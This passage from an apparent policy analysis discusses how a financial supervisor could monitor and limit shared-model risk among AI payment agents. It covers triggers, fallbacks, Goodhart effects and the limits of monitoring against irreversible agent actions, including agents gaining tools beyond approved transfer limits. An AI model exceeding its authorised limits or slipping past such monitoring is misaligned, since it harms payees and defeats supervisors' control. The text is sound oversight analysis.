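Judgement is also necessary when events differ from what the measures predict. Nagaraj and Lee recommend estimating risk both from the parts and from overall results, and treating a persistent gap between the two as a sign that something is missing. The suppliers' outage rates predict one day with 500 agents down every 14 months. At that rate, two such days would occur within three months only about 2 per cent of the time, so if they did, the supervisor should look for a dependency missing from its register. Blending the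 measures into one score would hide this gap.

### From closer reporting to limits

The response should depend on how much is at stake and how easy it would be to reverse. In order of cost, the supervisor could use four steps:

1. Closer reporting. Businesses on cloud A report changes of supplier weekly instead of monthly. This costs little and can stop at any time.
2. Exercises. Businesses test their fallbacks with real payments, and the providers show that they have room.
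3. Required fallbacks. Every critical business must have a tested route to a model on another cloud by a set date.
4. Limits. A supplier whose failure would stop too many critical businesses may not take on more of them until the figure falls. Applying the limit to new customers first avoids forcing hundreds of businesses to move at once.

To cut the number of stopped businesses from 130 to 100 for cloud A, 50 of the 150 affected businesses would have to recover within the day. Thirty already have a tested route to model 3, but model 3 has room for only 20. Another 20 businesses need routes, and model 3's provider has to make room for 30 more than it can take now, so requiring fallbacks would not be enough.

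The supervisor might have authority over the businesses' banks but not over that provider. Reed and colleagues argue that each party's responsibility should depend on its contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm, while the regulated user remains primarily responsible. On that basis, the businesses would be responsible for testing their routes and the provider for supplying the capacity it promises. A supervisor without authority over the provider could still require the businesses to buy reserved capacity, which the provider would then owe them by contract.

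### Automatic triggers or judgement

An automatic trigger removes the temptation to wait. Officials who impose a limit face complaints immediately, while the harm they prevent is invisible, so they have a reason to wait for another quarter of data. After regulators let failing savings institutions stay open in the 1980s, the US Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires supervisors to restrict a bank more severely as its capital falls below successive set levels.

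The law made inaction harder, but the deposit insurance fund still suffered heavy losses after 2008, in part because banks' reported capital fell only after their loans had gone bad. An automatic rule is no better than the indicator that triggers it, and it also commits the supervisor to act on false alarms.

Triggers can provoke the behaviour they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that ended stock trading for the day if the market fell by 7 per cent. Investors appear to have hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities suspended the rule after four days. A published rule that closed model 1 to new customers at 50 per cent could similarly make customers rush to sign up at 48 per cent.

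Danielsson (2024), in *AI and Systemic Risk*, a set of lecture slides, lists conditions for deciding which tasks financial authorities can hand over to AI, including enough data, fixed rules, clear objectives and mistakes whose consequences are not catastrophic. These conditions are also a good test for automatic triggers. Closer reporting and exercises meet them, since a mistaken exercise wastes a few hours. Limits on a provider fail the test because the data are sparse and an error would have serious consequences.

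For limits, guided discretion seems better. After a red reading, the supervisor would have to decide whether to act within, say, 30 days and publish its reasons either way. The countercyclical buffer guide works in much the same way. Merger law has a stronger version, in which a merger that crosses the HHI threshold is presumed harmful and the companies can try to rebut that presumption. For cloud A, a red reading could create a presumption that fallbacks should be required, unless the cloud company or its customers could show that the figure was wrong.

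Failures that spread quickly can justify an exception. In the seven-agent cascade, the median time between one failure and the next was 35 minutes, too short for a committee to meet. A rule could automatically suspend the sharing of a supplier's bank details when three agents reject the same number within an hour. Staff could lift the suspension after checking, so a false alarm would delay some payments but not cancel them.

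### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. According to the Lucas critique, one reason is that the pattern reflects how people behaved under the old policy, and they adapt to the new one. Danielsson cites both to explain why the financial system changes in response to regulation, and adds that most of these reactions stay hidden until a period of stress.

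The bank score has this problem. Studies have found that some large banks reduce the activities it counts at the end of the year, when regulators measure them, and expand them again afterwards. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end figures.

If the supervisor set a limit on the HHI, the provider of model 1 could sell the same model under two names. With 225 businesses on each, the HHI would fall from 3,550 to about 2,540, but the risk would stay the same. The share of critical businesses still stopped at 18:00 is harder to manipulate, because lowering it requires fallbacks that work in a test. Businesses that arrange such fallbacks to meet a target would also reduce the risk.

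Adaptation is harder to prevent when each business acts reasonably. Once every critical business has a fallback model, some will decide that they no longer need staff who can make payments by hand. The supervisor's old estimate of 200 manual payments an hour would then be too high, and an outage of both the main and fallback models would do more damage than before. Statistics from the earlier period would not show this. The best defence is to repeat the exercises after every new rule and recalculate the thresholds from the results.

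### Diversity at the price of quality

Limits on concentration could push businesses towards worse models. Capping each model at a third of the agents would move about 117 businesses off model 1. If their new models sent one more wrong payment per thousand, and each business made eight payments a day over 250 working days, together they would make about 234 extra wrong payments a year. Unless the new models were also more reliable, the average number of agents down would not fall, and the only benefit would be smaller joint outages.

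*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* reports that reducing ρ from 0.7 to 0.3 had little effect on performance in a trading simulation. Because the result comes from simulated trading under the paper's own assumptions, it is weak evidence about whether businesses lose by giving up the model they prefer.

Requiring fallbacks instead of caps would avoid most of the extra wrong payments. If all 450 businesses kept model 1 and used a worse model only during its outages, which total about two and a half working days a year, they would send about nine extra wrong payments. They would need a fallback provider with enough spare capacity. A fallback would not protect them from errors that nobody notices, because they would have no reason to switch. The supervisor should therefore require fallbacks before it considers caps, and reserve caps for cases where a shared mistake would do severe harm.

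Diverse agents also may not be independent. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents with entirely different models can still develop a common risk if they rely more on one another under stress. In their simulation, each agent took on 10 per cent of its peers' average harm in calm conditions and 60 per cent in bad ones. The average harm was 0.294 in the worst 5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.173 overall. Adding agents would not close this gap, but splitting them into 16 groups that faced separate conditions closed about four fifths of it.

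Nobody has tested whether agents rely more on one another under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. Payment agents would be an example if they consulted one another about bank details more often on payday. The supervisor could check the message logs for this before spending money on diversity.

### A tolerance as a licence to fail

Publishing a tolerance may encourage providers to treat it as the standard they have to meet. If a three-hour outage from noon on an ordinary day breaks no rule, the provider of model 1 has less reason to pay engineers to fix outages in 20 minutes. A two-hour outage at noon every week would not breach the 18:00 deadline either, as long as it never fell on a payday, but it would delay payments by a total of about 216,000 payment-hours a year.

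Keeping the tolerance secret would be worse, because businesses could not plan for it and nobody could hold the supervisor to it. A better answer is to add a yearly limit, such as 50,000 payment-hours, which the weekly outages would reach in the thirteenth week. The amber threshold also helps, because it triggers a response before any payment is late. Providers would still have some freedom to do the minimum, but customers can demand more in their contracts.

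### Whether monitoring can reduce the risk of a shared model

The most fundamental objection is that watching a shared dependence does nothing to reduce it. Nagaraj and Lee make this argument for actions that nobody can undo. They assume that such an action happens in an instant and that its rate depends only on what the agents are able to do. A monitor learns of the action when it has already happened, so the chance of at least one such event over T years is:

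1 − e^(−ΛT)

Here Λ is the average number of events a year. If Λ is 0.02, the chance of at least one event over ten years is 18 per cent, regardless of how many monitors are in place. Removing the agents' ability to take half of those actions would reduce it to about 10 per cent.

In their result for a shared model, the avoidable harm in the worst cases is proportional to g(1 − c), where g is the share of agents exposed to the common fault and c is the strength of prevention. Suppose a fault in model 1 strikes on one day in 100 and makes half of its 450 agents each send £10,000 irreversibly to the wrong account. The loss on such a day is £2.25 million, and the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of days is £450,000. Halving the number of exposed agents would halve this average, and so would blocking half of the transfers. Hiring more people to read the logs would not change it, because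 the money would already have gone.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but payments do not always satisfy them. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if an action takes time to become final, intervening before then can work. They reasonably classify a compulsory delay as prevention, since someone has to build it in beforehand, but a delay is useless unless someone is looking for errors while it lasts.

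Suppose banks held agents' payments for four hours and a fault produced nine wrong payments an hour. Staff who checked one payment in 20 would have an 84 per cent chance of finding the fault before the first wrong payment left. Without checks, the hold would only delay every payment by four hours. The hold would also conflict with the tolerance, because a payment that arrived after 14:00 would miss the 18:00 deadline. The banks could hold only large payments and payments to new account numbers, where a mistake would be costliest.

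The formula also counts only whether an irreversible event happens. If model 1's agents sent wrong transfers over an afternoon, a monitor could not reverse the first one but could stop the next hundred. Monitoring can also change Λ over longer periods, because a near miss may persuade a business to remove its agent's authority to make large transfers. The model excludes this effect by holding the rate constant.

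Finally, the proof does not show how large the risk is. The argument for structural measures would hold equally for a risk of one event in ten years and one in ten thousand years, but only the higher risk would justify forcing hundreds of businesses to change models. The supervisor needs data on exposures, near misses and outages to estimate which is closer.

Structural measures also need monitoring, because later changes can undo them. A bank may approve an agent that cannot send more than £10,000, and the agent may later gain a tool that lets it send more. A business may switch to model 3 to get off cloud A, and model 3's provider may then move to cloud A.
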